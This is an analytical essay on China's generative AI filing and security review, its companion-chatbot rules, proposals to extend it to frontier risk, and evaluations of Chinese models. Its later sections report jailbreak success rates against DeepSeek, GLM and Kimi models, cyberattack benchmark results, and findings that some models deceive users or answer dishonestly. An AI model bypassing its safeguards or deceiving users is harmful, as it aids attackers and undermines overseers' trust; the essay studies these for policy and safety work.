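Zhang, a law professor, thinks the Interim Measures give the public little protection and matter mainly as a signal. The idea comes from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who pointed out that a law can change behavior by informing and coordinating people, apart from any punishment. Investors had good reason to be nervous in 2023, because a crackdown from 2020 to 2022 had cut more than $1 trillion from the value of China's big technology companies. The final Interim Measures were much softer than the draft, so investors, regulators and judges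 could infer that the officials who wanted AI to grow had prevailed. In November 2023, for example, a Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI-generated image, and the presiding judge later said this would encourage people to use AI for creative work.

Zhang gives several reasons for the leniency. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would restrain its own projects. American limits on chip exports and the economic slump of 2023 made officials more eager to help the companies. Harms such as discrimination and job losses had not yet threatened social stability.

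She disapproves of this leniency. It may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American rivals, but she thinks it also makes AI accidents, and even disasters, more likely.

### Registration or license in practice

Zhang's claim about the filing itself is a small part of her paper. She calls the original procedure a licensing requirement and says no other country had one. But she writes that officials relaxed it from late 2023, and that many companies were "merely required to register" their assessments with local CAC offices. She bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, when the change was at most a few months old.

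Around the same time, Matt Sheehan reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Chinese authorities keep registries of construction projects, published books and car colors, and filing an entry normally just creates a record. The algorithm registry worked this way when it began in 2022. After generative AI took off in 2023, according to Sheehan, officials withheld acceptance until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models". Officials and companies at first worked out informally what was "safe enough", and then TC260's draft standard of October 2023 set numerical criteria for it.

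Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than short quotations suggest. Both think the procedure worked like licensing in the summer of 2023, but they differ on whether it still did by the end of the year. For public chatbots, later evidence favors Sheehan's view that it did. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 still described officials testing models and sending them back for retraining, and under Guangzhou's guide, applications go to Beijing for further review. Zhang's interviewees may have been thinking of products that needed only the lighter procedure, or of clients who dealt only with a local office and never saw what happened afterwards.

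The time a filing takes also suggests that the process is more than registration. The 2022 provisions give the CAC about six weeks to accept a filing or, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes, reject it with reasons, but a generative AI filing usually takes two to five months. The time a company spends fixing its model may not count toward the six weeks, but a regulator that only kept records would have no reason to ask for fixes.

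### What changed between the draft and the final text

Zhang's main evidence of leniency is the revision of the Interim Measures. The table compares the April 2023 draft with the official Chinese text of the final version. The draft text comes from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
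|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | All generative AI services for the public, before launch (Art. 6) | Only services that can sway opinion or mobilize people, with no mention of timing (Art. 17) |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the mainland public has no access (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy (Art. 4) |
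| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve it (Art. 7) |
| Forbidden output | Retrain or otherwise prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model by retraining or similar means, report it (Art. 14) |
| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No ban (Art. 11) |
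| Misuse by users | Suspend or cut off users who break the law or violate social ethics (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or cut off users who break the law (Art. 14) |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The final text eased nearly every draft requirement in the table for companies. It also added articles that support the industry by encouraging shared computing power and public training data. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call the draft's standard of truth and accuracy "effectively impossible" to meet. They report that Chinese scholars publicly proposed softer wording while Baidu and other big companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also trace several changes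 to comments from companies and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry.

Some of the concessions are smaller than they look. In Chinese, the draft's article on scope can be read as covering research only when it leads to a public service, so the exemption may mostly have clarified that other research was not covered. The final text drops the draft's requirement that users give their real names, but the deep synthesis provisions already required this. The fine also partly remains, because Article 17 refers companies to the 2022 algorithm provisions, which allow a fine in the same range when a company fails to file and either the case is serious or the company refuses to correct the failure.

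The final text also kept retraining, which Article 14 names as a way to correct the model, and dropped only the three-month deadline for it. Sun and Zeng leave this out when they describe the text as merely requiring companies to stop, block and remove illegal content. They also present the security assessment as a new burden that balanced the lighter penalties, although the draft had already required one for every public service.

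The rules on political content hardly softened. The final list still bans subversion, separatism and the rest, and it adds harm to the national image. Outside political content, the draft gave writing malicious software as an example of misuse for which a company must suspend or cut off a user. The final text refers only to illegal activities, which should cover malware written for an attack, but it no longer names malware.

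The larger problem with treating the comparison as evidence of leniency is that the two texts don't show what officials did in practice. The draft required companies to apply for an assessment before launch, and the final text loosened this by dropping the word "before". Officials nevertheless made the practice stricter by building a procedure in which they test a chatbot before the public can use it.

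### Workload, shortcuts and risk tiers

Filing has become easier since then in some ways. In August 2024 the CAC promised to cut the cost of filing and to improve the system of standards for "classification and grading". A few months earlier, one of Bit Wise's lawyers had reported that the agency was overloaded and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models.

The CAC had done something similar with data in spring 2024, when it relaxed the requirement that companies get a security assessment before sending certain data abroad, partly because it couldn't keep up with the applications. For AI, the main relief so far has been the lighter registration for products that call a filed model, which now accounts for most new entries.

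Risk tiers already have a basis in law. Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for "tolerant and prudent" supervision by category and grade, and Article 16 requires regulators to write the graded rules. The Asia Society expected China to adopt such a risk-based system and pointed to a model AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, which would require licenses only for applications on a "negative list".

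The effect on safety depends on what counts as high risk. If officials rank services by their influence on public opinion, a chemistry tutor with a few thousand users will be in the lowest tier, even if its model can provide detailed information about nerve agents. Ranking by model capabilities would place that tutor near the top and let many harmless chatbots through. Either approach would save the CAC work, but its existing expertise is in public opinion.

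Filings have also sped up, which Singer and Sheehan take as a sign that the CAC has grown confident in its ability to control what chatbots say. They suggest that officials may have concluded that chatbots threaten the party less than social media does, since a chatbot's mistake reaches one user while a forbidden post about Tiananmen can reach millions. Companies also had time to learn what officials wanted, which would speed up approvals even if officials were just as strict as before.

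The point about a single user is a sensible reason to relax about politics, but it doesn't apply to weapons, where one answer can be enough to do serious harm. If officials have sped up reviews because occasional slips no longer worry them much, their reasoning fits frontier risk badly.

The CAC is still adding duties. In April 2026 it and four other agencies issued measures on humanlike AI companions, which a University of Cologne blog calls the world's first national rules of their kind. An official quoted in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) counted around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. The article's examples are mostly guidelines for using AI in particular sectors, so the count is weak evidence of strictness. It does fit Zhang's view that the government uses rules to promote the technology as well as to control it.

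### Launches that officials delayed

Zhang cites the first approvals as evidence that the requirement hardly slowed anyone. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, 11 companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan, received permission to open their services to the public.

Baidu had been waiting much longer than two weeks. It released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users about a month before the April draft, and the approval came more than five months after that release. Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve a product it had rushed out, and nobody has published how much. Still, one of the most powerful technology companies in China, in a race to answer ChatGPT, didn't open its chatbot to everyone until officials agreed.

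In January 2024, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models and that only about 40 had been approved. The CAC's own count was somewhat higher. Zhang sees the unapproved models as a gap in supervision rather than a queue, since a company can use a model internally or sell it to other businesses without a filing. Some of these models may have been awaiting approval, while others didn't need it. Bit Wise also suggested that the hurdle might push some companies toward business customers, or lead them to launch abroad while they waited for a result at home.

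Foreign products have had a harder time, though often for reasons other than the filing. By February 2023, before the CAC published its draft, authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. An app store, apparently Apple's, removed about 100 ChatGPT-style apps that summer, and Zhang writes that Apple was acting on an order. Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows the CAC to have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. OpenAI itself doesn't accept users in China.

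Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024, but their Chinese filing was not complete until July 2026. It isn't clear how much of that time Apple spent waiting for officials. Keeping foreign rivals out helps Chinese developers, so in this respect strictness also serves industry.

### What it costs to skip the filing

Known penalties for launching without a filing are few, and they rarely involve money. The Sichuan company that skipped both its labels and its security assessment only had to take its program offline. Zhang wrote in 2024 that authorities had not yet used the AI rules to hold any Chinese AI company accountable for infringements. The labeling cases have since made that statement out of date, but even ByteDance was not fined.

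Fines would hardly matter, since the maximum under the 2022 provisions is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Some local governments pay up to 5 million yuan for a completed filing, fifty times the maximum fine. Losing access to app stores and users is a much more serious threat to a company than the fine.

A small developer with a website and no app faces a weaker threat, at least until someone notices it. But a company that wants millions of customers has no practical way to avoid filing.

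### What nobody can see

Zhang and Sheehan could settle much of their disagreement if the CAC published what happens to applications. The public list had 1,245 services at the end of October 2026, but it does not show how many applied. If there were 1,300 applicants, about 96 percent got through, and the review is close to a formality. If there were 3,000, fewer than half have got through so far.

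A count of refusals wouldn't be enough to show how strict filing is, because officials can keep a product off the market for a year without refusing it. To detect such delays, outsiders would need the date of each application, including those still pending. Estimates of the usual wait probably come from companies that completed the process, which would leave out the slowest cases and make filing look faster than it is. Some companies may also have dropped a product after a lawyer told them it had no chance, and no government record would show that.

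The reasons for delays are just as hidden, so outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous answer about weapons has ever caused one. They also cannot tell whether large companies get faster treatment than start-ups, or whether officials are more lenient when the economy is weak, as Zhang's argument would imply.

### A power to delay

The filing is in effect a power to delay that officials can use as much or as little as they like. The Hong Kong law firm Haldanes says the filings are meant to let regulators see which services are on the market and "provide oversight as necessary". Officials decide what oversight is necessary. Jia Kai, a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made a similar point about TC260-003, saying its effect depended on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it.

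This explains how Zhang and Sheehan could both find evidence for their views. A requirement like this can be a formality for one company and delay another by five months, and officials can tighten or loosen it without changing the rules. Zhang herself warns that interim measures are a weak commitment, so companies can't count on the leniency lasting.

If the review included a real test for frontier risk, failing it could delay a leading Chinese laboratory's best model for months, while an American competitor released something better. A few weeks of fine-tuning can correct a chatbot that says the wrong thing about Taiwan, but a model that gives expert help with a virus may have no quick fix, because the same knowledge is part of what makes it good at biology.

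The CAC would face strong pressure to approve the model. The planning commission and the science and industry ministries, which all signed the Interim Measures, want AI to grow. The laboratory's home city may have paid the laboratory to file. The CAC has already made concessions on accuracy, training data and fines, and because it doesn't publish test results, the public wouldn't know if it made another.

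Chinese leaders will still put heavy burdens on a national champion when they think the security of the party or the state is at stake. During the crackdown, regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. More recently, according to reports cited by Singer and Sheehan, provincial authorities have screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff have handed in their passports because they may know state secrets. This concern for security is also why, when regulators revised the rules in the summer of 2023, they kept the ban on subversion but dropped the guarantee of accurate training data.

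Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and loosen it when it feels behind. If that pattern holds, officials would be least willing to enforce a frontier test when Chinese laboratories are racing to catch up, which is also when the laboratories would be most tempted to cut corners on safety. The pattern doesn't clearly predict what Beijing will do now, because Singer and Sheehan saw strong AI companies alongside a weak economy, a combination Beijing hadn't faced in the earlier cycles.

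The most likely result is probably a compromise. Officials might let the laboratory launch with extra filters and a promise to do better, or limit the riskiest features to approved customers. They would hold the model back for long only if senior leaders already saw that kind of failure as a threat to the state. Zhang's account of how China handles crises suggests that serious damage might bring leaders to that view. In her examples, which include Covid-19 and the property market, the government acted with great force, but only after the damage had become hard to reverse.

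## The view that the review could be turned to frontier risk

Chinese officials already test public chatbots before launch and can delay their release until satisfied with them. Some researchers think officials could use the same power to check whether models can help with weapons, can hack, or show signs that people could lose control of them. Bit Wise suggested in passing in 2024 that if the filing really works as a license, it gives the state more social control now but could also become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks".

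Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a proposal in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They argue that China's existing rules on assessment, monitoring and incident response "provide a foundation that could be extended" to more severe threats. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk, and they want leading developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which commit a developer in advance to specific safeguards if its model turns out to have specific dangerous abilities. In a blog post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Kodama writes more bluntly that if Beijing can make companies test their models for 31 content risks, it can "absolutely" make them run some tests of whether the models would help with biological weapons.

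### Tools that regulators reuse

Matt Sheehan's studies of how China makes its AI rules give this view its best support. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) separates a rule's content from its structure. One government can use a registry or a model audit to control speech, and another can use the same tool to oversee automated decisions. Sheehan describes the algorithm registry as "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later rule easier to write, because ministries can refer to it and change only what companies must disclose.

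The registry's origins were only partly political. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan traces the earliest public call for one to 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment found through a Baidu advertisement. The legal scholar Liu Deliang wanted Baidu to register its search algorithm so regulators could tell whether the company had tampered with results for money. Years later, an expert advising the CAC pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

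Officials later added model testing to the registry with hardly any change in the law. If they could add tests of political content under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the article's wording wouldn't obviously stop them from adding tests for weapons risks.

China has also used AI rules for non-political purposes since the beginning. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery apps set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights, and some died. Advisers who worked on the 2022 provisions told Sheehan that the article and the outcry over it led to a clause protecting workers' pay and rest. An engineering manager at one delivery platform said that changing the algorithm became a top priority. Meituan, another platform, said in its filing that it calculated four delivery times and used the longest. Riders' conditions still seem grueling, however.

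The market regulator co-signed the final version of the same provisions, which added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely at the regulator's request. An agency that knows about biological or cyber threats could add a requirement on frontier risk in the same way. But the clauses on workers and competition only gave companies new duties and did not require officials to learn to test for anything.

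*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) lists labeling, companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents as more recent uses of the same tools. The rules on companion chatbots are the best test of the argument so far, because they deal with a new kind of harm and require an assessment.

### Companion chatbots

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) described the December 2025 draft as moving "well beyond" the earlier concern with online content.

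*Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the final duties article by article. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or other close virtual relationships. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any companion service. Companies must also provide a minors' mode with time limits, regular reminders of the real world, and controls that let guardians block characters and restrict spending.

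The rules on dependence apply to adults too. Companies may not pander to users excessively, encourage emotional reliance or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They must warn users who seem to be growing dependent, remind everyone after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave without obstacles. If a user talks clearly about suicide, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

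A company must carry out a security assessment when it launches a companion service, when it makes major technical changes, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers eight areas, including training data and protections for minors and elderly people.

Some of these rules would suit frontier risk. The ban on encouraging dependence concerns how a system behaves over time, whereas most content rules concern what it says in a single answer. The duty to reassess after a major technical change would also be useful. But the user thresholds measure a service's reach. The draft also left out companies' internal use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final measures also cover only services offered to the public.

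The table shows the main changes from the draft. It draws on Singer and Sheehan, on AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), and on Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Humanlike services that interact emotionally with users | Only services with sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions for customer service, work and study tools |
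| User clearly raises suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's permission | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
| Mode for minors | One mode | Different modes for different age groups |
| User numbers that trigger an assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | Unchanged |

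Regulators tightened the protection of children but dropped requirements that AI Safety in China thought companies would struggle to meet at scale. The human takeover could also make a crisis worse, as the scholar Jeremy Daum pointed out, because a stranger would suddenly join a private conversation. A frontier test would probably go through similar bargaining, and companies would push hardest against its most expensive parts.

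The measures had a large effect before officials were known to have punished anyone under them. Tencent closed the companion feature in its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qianwen followed on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their companions' data to its sister app Maoxiang. Roeingh mentions no order to close these features, so the companies may have decided that the new duties weren't worth the trouble in a general chatbot. This suggests officials have considerable leverage, though a company loses much less by giving up a side feature than by giving up its best model.

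Compliance looks weaker in the services that remain. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and children can get around identity checks by using someone else's ID.

One companion service completed the filing in September or October 2026. It appears to be the first to do so, although the CAC (国家网信办) doesn't describe it that way in its November notice. As Sheehan's argument would predict, officials evidently reviewed it within the existing filing system rather than building a separate one.

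It is unclear how they tested it for dependence. In February, TC260 had only begun asking for proposals for an accompanying standard. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, had suggested that a conversation count as an "emotional interaction" if it shows any two of three signs: the system actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its answers, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style. That test would help decide which conversations the rules cover, but not whether a chatbot makes people dependent. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) still saw a need to add a risk evaluation at the outset.

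The new binding rules were in force ten months after TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework named addiction to humanlike AI as a risk in September 2025. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, the same framework covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so binding rules on those risks could follow in the same way.

But they would probably lack the same public pressure. Chinese policy experts often cited the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot, and a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors found signs of AI dependence in over 20 percent. Sheehan finds the CAC unusually responsive to public anger because its job includes monitoring online discussion. AI help with a biological weapon might not anger the public until someone had used the weapon.

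### Models that run on phones

In its November notice, the CAC also counted three services that run generative AI on phones. These services do at least some of their processing on the phone instead of sending every request to the company's servers. In 2023 Sheehan pointed out that the deep synthesis provisions covered only services provided over the internet, which left out generative AI that works offline. The filing system now covers at least some of these products, including Apple's.

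The extension shows that officials can review a model wherever it runs. Review before launch also matters more for a model on a phone, since the company may be unable to see misuse or cut off a user who is offline. But models small enough to run on a phone are among the least likely to pose frontier risks, so the extension does not bring more dangerous models under review.

### What would carry over

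A review of frontier risk could use much of the access officials already have. Guangzhou's guide requires an unfiltered test account, which is a good start. It doesn't require the other things a full capability test needs, such as a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, but officials could insist on them because they can withhold a filing number.

Companies are also used to running prescribed tests, signing the results and correcting whatever officials dislike. TC260 can revise those tests fairly quickly, since it turned its first technical document into a national standard in 14 months. Zhang and colleagues go further and see the standard's numerical limits as proof that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. That conclusion seems too strong, because the limits don't measure what a model could help someone do.

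The expertise the CAC lacks is harder to supply. Sheehan recounts an early meeting at which CAC officials understood so little about ByteDance's algorithms that the company's staff resorted to metaphors to explain them. The officials have had years of practice since then, and the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. But commenting on a draft regulation is very different from spending weeks testing a model. An official trained in content security can recognize a forbidden opinion about Taiwan, but would need a virologist to judge whether a laboratory procedure works.

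Testers would also need secure facilities. An ordinary provincial office is a poor place to store test questions and answers about biological weapons, and tests of hacking ability need a network cut off from the internet. Companies would want assurance that nobody could steal an unreleased model during testing.

The 90 percent pass mark doesn't help regulators decide how much dangerous ability is too much, but they could borrow from other frameworks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to define tiers of risk, at least one of them beyond what any current model can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents. Regulators would still have to decide how much of a reduction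 is unacceptable and how to measure it.

Drawing out a model's abilities may be the hardest skill to acquire. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 2 percent of attempts when an examiner gives it simple instructions, but in 40 percent when a specialist gives it good tools and a better plan. An examiner who makes 20 attempts with simple instructions has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.98²⁰), and may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

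Sheehan notes that research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States, and thinks both countries would benefit from sharing their approaches to testing. Such exchanges are delicate because learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it.

Kodama is therefore probably right that the state could order companies to run these tests, but it is much less certain that its examiners could tell a good test from a bad one. Without that skill, they would have to accept whatever the companies reported.

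### What a frontier module would require

Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, suggested that regulators could write the evaluations Chinese laboratories already run into rules for developers. One way to do this would be to add a frontier module to the existing filing. It might work like this:

1. **Select models by ability.** A company notifies the CAC when a model exceeds a set amount of training computation or scores highly on a short screening test. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations as its threshold for systemic risk. The screening test would catch smaller models that are unusually capable, and the number of users wouldn't matter.
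2. **File a safety policy.** The company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would be too high, and what it would do about them.
3. **Provide full access.** Testers get the version meant for the public, a version without filters and a version trained not to refuse, along with tools and enough computing time.
4. **Run the company's tests.** The company starts with cheap tests, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. A high score leads to harder tests, such as trials with novices.
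5. **Repeat the important tests independently.** Specialists in a secure laboratory try to get more out of the model than the company did. If they succeed by a wide margin, the company has to redo its tests.
6. **Judge each risk separately.** A good result on hacking can't make up for a bad one on biology.
7. **Decide on the filing.** Below the yellow line, the model continues through the normal process. Between the lines, the company adds safeguards and experts try to defeat them. Above the red line, the CAC withholds the filing number.
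8. **Test again after major changes.** The company also reports serious incidents, and the CAC publishes how many models it tested and how many failed.

If the company plans to publish the model's weights, officials would have to base their decision on the version without safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model could remove them.

The filing already includes basic versions of the access in the third step and the power to withhold approval in the seventh, and the companion rules include reassessment after major changes. The independent tests and the thresholds would be almost entirely new.

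The number of models need not be a problem. If 20 new models a year met the conditions for the module, it would apply to about 3 percent of filings at the current rate. One well-equipped national team could review them, so provincial offices wouldn't each need their own virologists.

That team might not belong to the CAC. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that the agency would keep its leading role once regulation moved beyond online content. Another body could do the testing while the CAC still issued the filing number, but the rules would have to specify whether the CAC could approve a model that failed the tests.

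## Whether filed models are safer against severe misuse and loss of control

The review currently has no section on frontier risks, but it might still reduce them indirectly. A model trained to refuse questions about subversion may also refuse some about nerve agents, and a filter built to block forbidden speech could catch a few dangerous requests. If so, models that passed the review should do fairly well when outside teams test their safeguards.

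The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM). Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have compared Chinese models with foreign ones. The results show that a completed filing doesn't guarantee strong protection against severe misuse. It is harder to tell whether filing provides some protection, because nobody has published a test designed to answer that question.

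All three companies offer public chatbots in China, which requires a filing. But the registry lists model families, so outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the particular versions discussed below.

### Which version the testers used

The filing covers a service inside China, including any filters the company has added. People abroad may use the company's foreign interface, which can have different filters, or another firm's servers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the service's filters. In Ryan and colleagues' censorship audit, one Alibaba model answered far more sensitive prompts on an American host than on Alibaba's own service. A filed chatbot could likewise block a question about weapons that the model would answer without the filters.

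The table shows what CAISI tested in its recent evaluations of these companies' models. CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to evaluate Kimi K3.

| Model | Results published | Subject of the tests | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capabilities | Weights on the evaluator's own servers |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capabilities and safeguards | Downloaded weights, no added filters |
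| DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | July 2026 | Safeguards, for comparison with GLM-5.2 | Self-hosted setup, no added filters |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capabilities and safeguards | Not named, but tested before the planned release of the weights |

None of these rounds is known to have tested the filed service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests of the companies' own interfaces might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI also left the American models' filters on when it tested safeguards, so it compared complete American services with Chinese models on their own. That is reasonable for judging what somebody could do with a downloaded copy, but it is a poor way to judge the filing because it leaves out the filters a Chinese company may have built to pass.

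The headline results from Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory are for models as a whole and don't separate the Chinese service from the weights.

A safety test in English could miss some of the effect of filing if companies train their models mainly for Chinese-speaking examiners. When CAISI examined an earlier Kimi model in late 2025, it found heavy political censorship in Chinese but little in English.

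### What the models can do

Nothing in the filing standard would make a model worse at biology or hacking, so the review is unlikely to reduce these abilities, which determine how much harm a failed safeguard could cause.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and natural science, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on.

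Kimi K3 was stronger at hacking than the earlier Chinese models but well behind the best American ones. In one of the two tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

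The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and a real attacker could try more than ten times. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems.

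Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later, on 14 August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

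GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by two months, and a filing usually takes two to five months. Even a perfect test of GLM-5.2's dangerous abilities could have been out of date by the time officials issued a filing number.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's results seem more reassuring but are older. In July 2025, the laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models alongside the framework of yellow and red lines it wrote with Concordia. The tests covered seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. All the models fell in the green or yellow zones, so the laboratory judged that some needed stronger safeguards but none had to be withheld.

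In its later round, the laboratory used harder tests and added 17 complex scenarios to its cyberattack benchmark. It reports that reasoning models have become much better at persuasion and manipulation, which it calls a critical safety risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the laboratory's first evaluations a significant step forward, but describes Chinese work of this kind as far less developed than American and British work.

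According to the headline of Concordia's August 2026 monitor update in AI Safety in China, risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The monitor also covers foreign models, so the headline doesn't show that any filed Chinese model crossed it. Part of the rise may also come from new tests, since Concordia had just launched version 2.0 of the platform.

### Whether the models refuse to help

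The filing would be most likely to affect safeguards, since companies already have to show that their models refuse certain questions.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common attack on its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. CAISI didn't specify in its announcement whether it tested DeepSeek's service or the model's weights. R1 belongs to a family that DeepSeek had filed, and R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

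GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests, such as developing an attack or sabotaging a system. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 publicly known attacks.

The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the requests may have differed between the two rounds, but it fits Concordia's May 2026 finding that safeguards against misuse were improving. In Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only 40 percent of models scored above 80 for safeguards and 20 percent scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test.

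Filing probably doesn't explain much of this improvement. Companies had to file throughout the period, and the national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept nearly all of its predecessor's numbers. A requirement that barely changed can't easily explain why one model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests and another refuses most of them. Examiners may have toughened their unpublished questions, but it is at least as likely that Z.ai put more work into safeguards than DeepSeek had.

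CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required working through the steps of building an attack but had no openly malicious wording, and the model refused none of them. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that often refused such work would probably have refused at least one. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained to pass a content test. An overtly malicious question resembles the questions in a company's refusal bank, whereas a request to get software working looks like ordinary engineering. But developers anywhere might produce the same pattern by training mainly on chat, so it doesn't show that filing was the cause.

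GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison but many more than the American ones. CAISI scored how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer would count against a model as much as a dangerous one.

GLM-5.3 has the most worrying results because it combines strong hacking ability with weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple attacks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

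According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai described several layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy has only the trained refusals, which its user can remove. UK AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, its developer can never withdraw it or control access to it.

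### Signs of weak control

Tests for loss of control look for early signs, such as a model deceiving its users, ignoring instructions or carrying out tasks it should refuse. The evidence is thinner than for misuse and shows less improvement.

Concordia reported in May 2026 that safety against loss of control had stagnated while misuse safeguards improved. Its first report had found widespread problems with honesty. Concordia treats these as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50.

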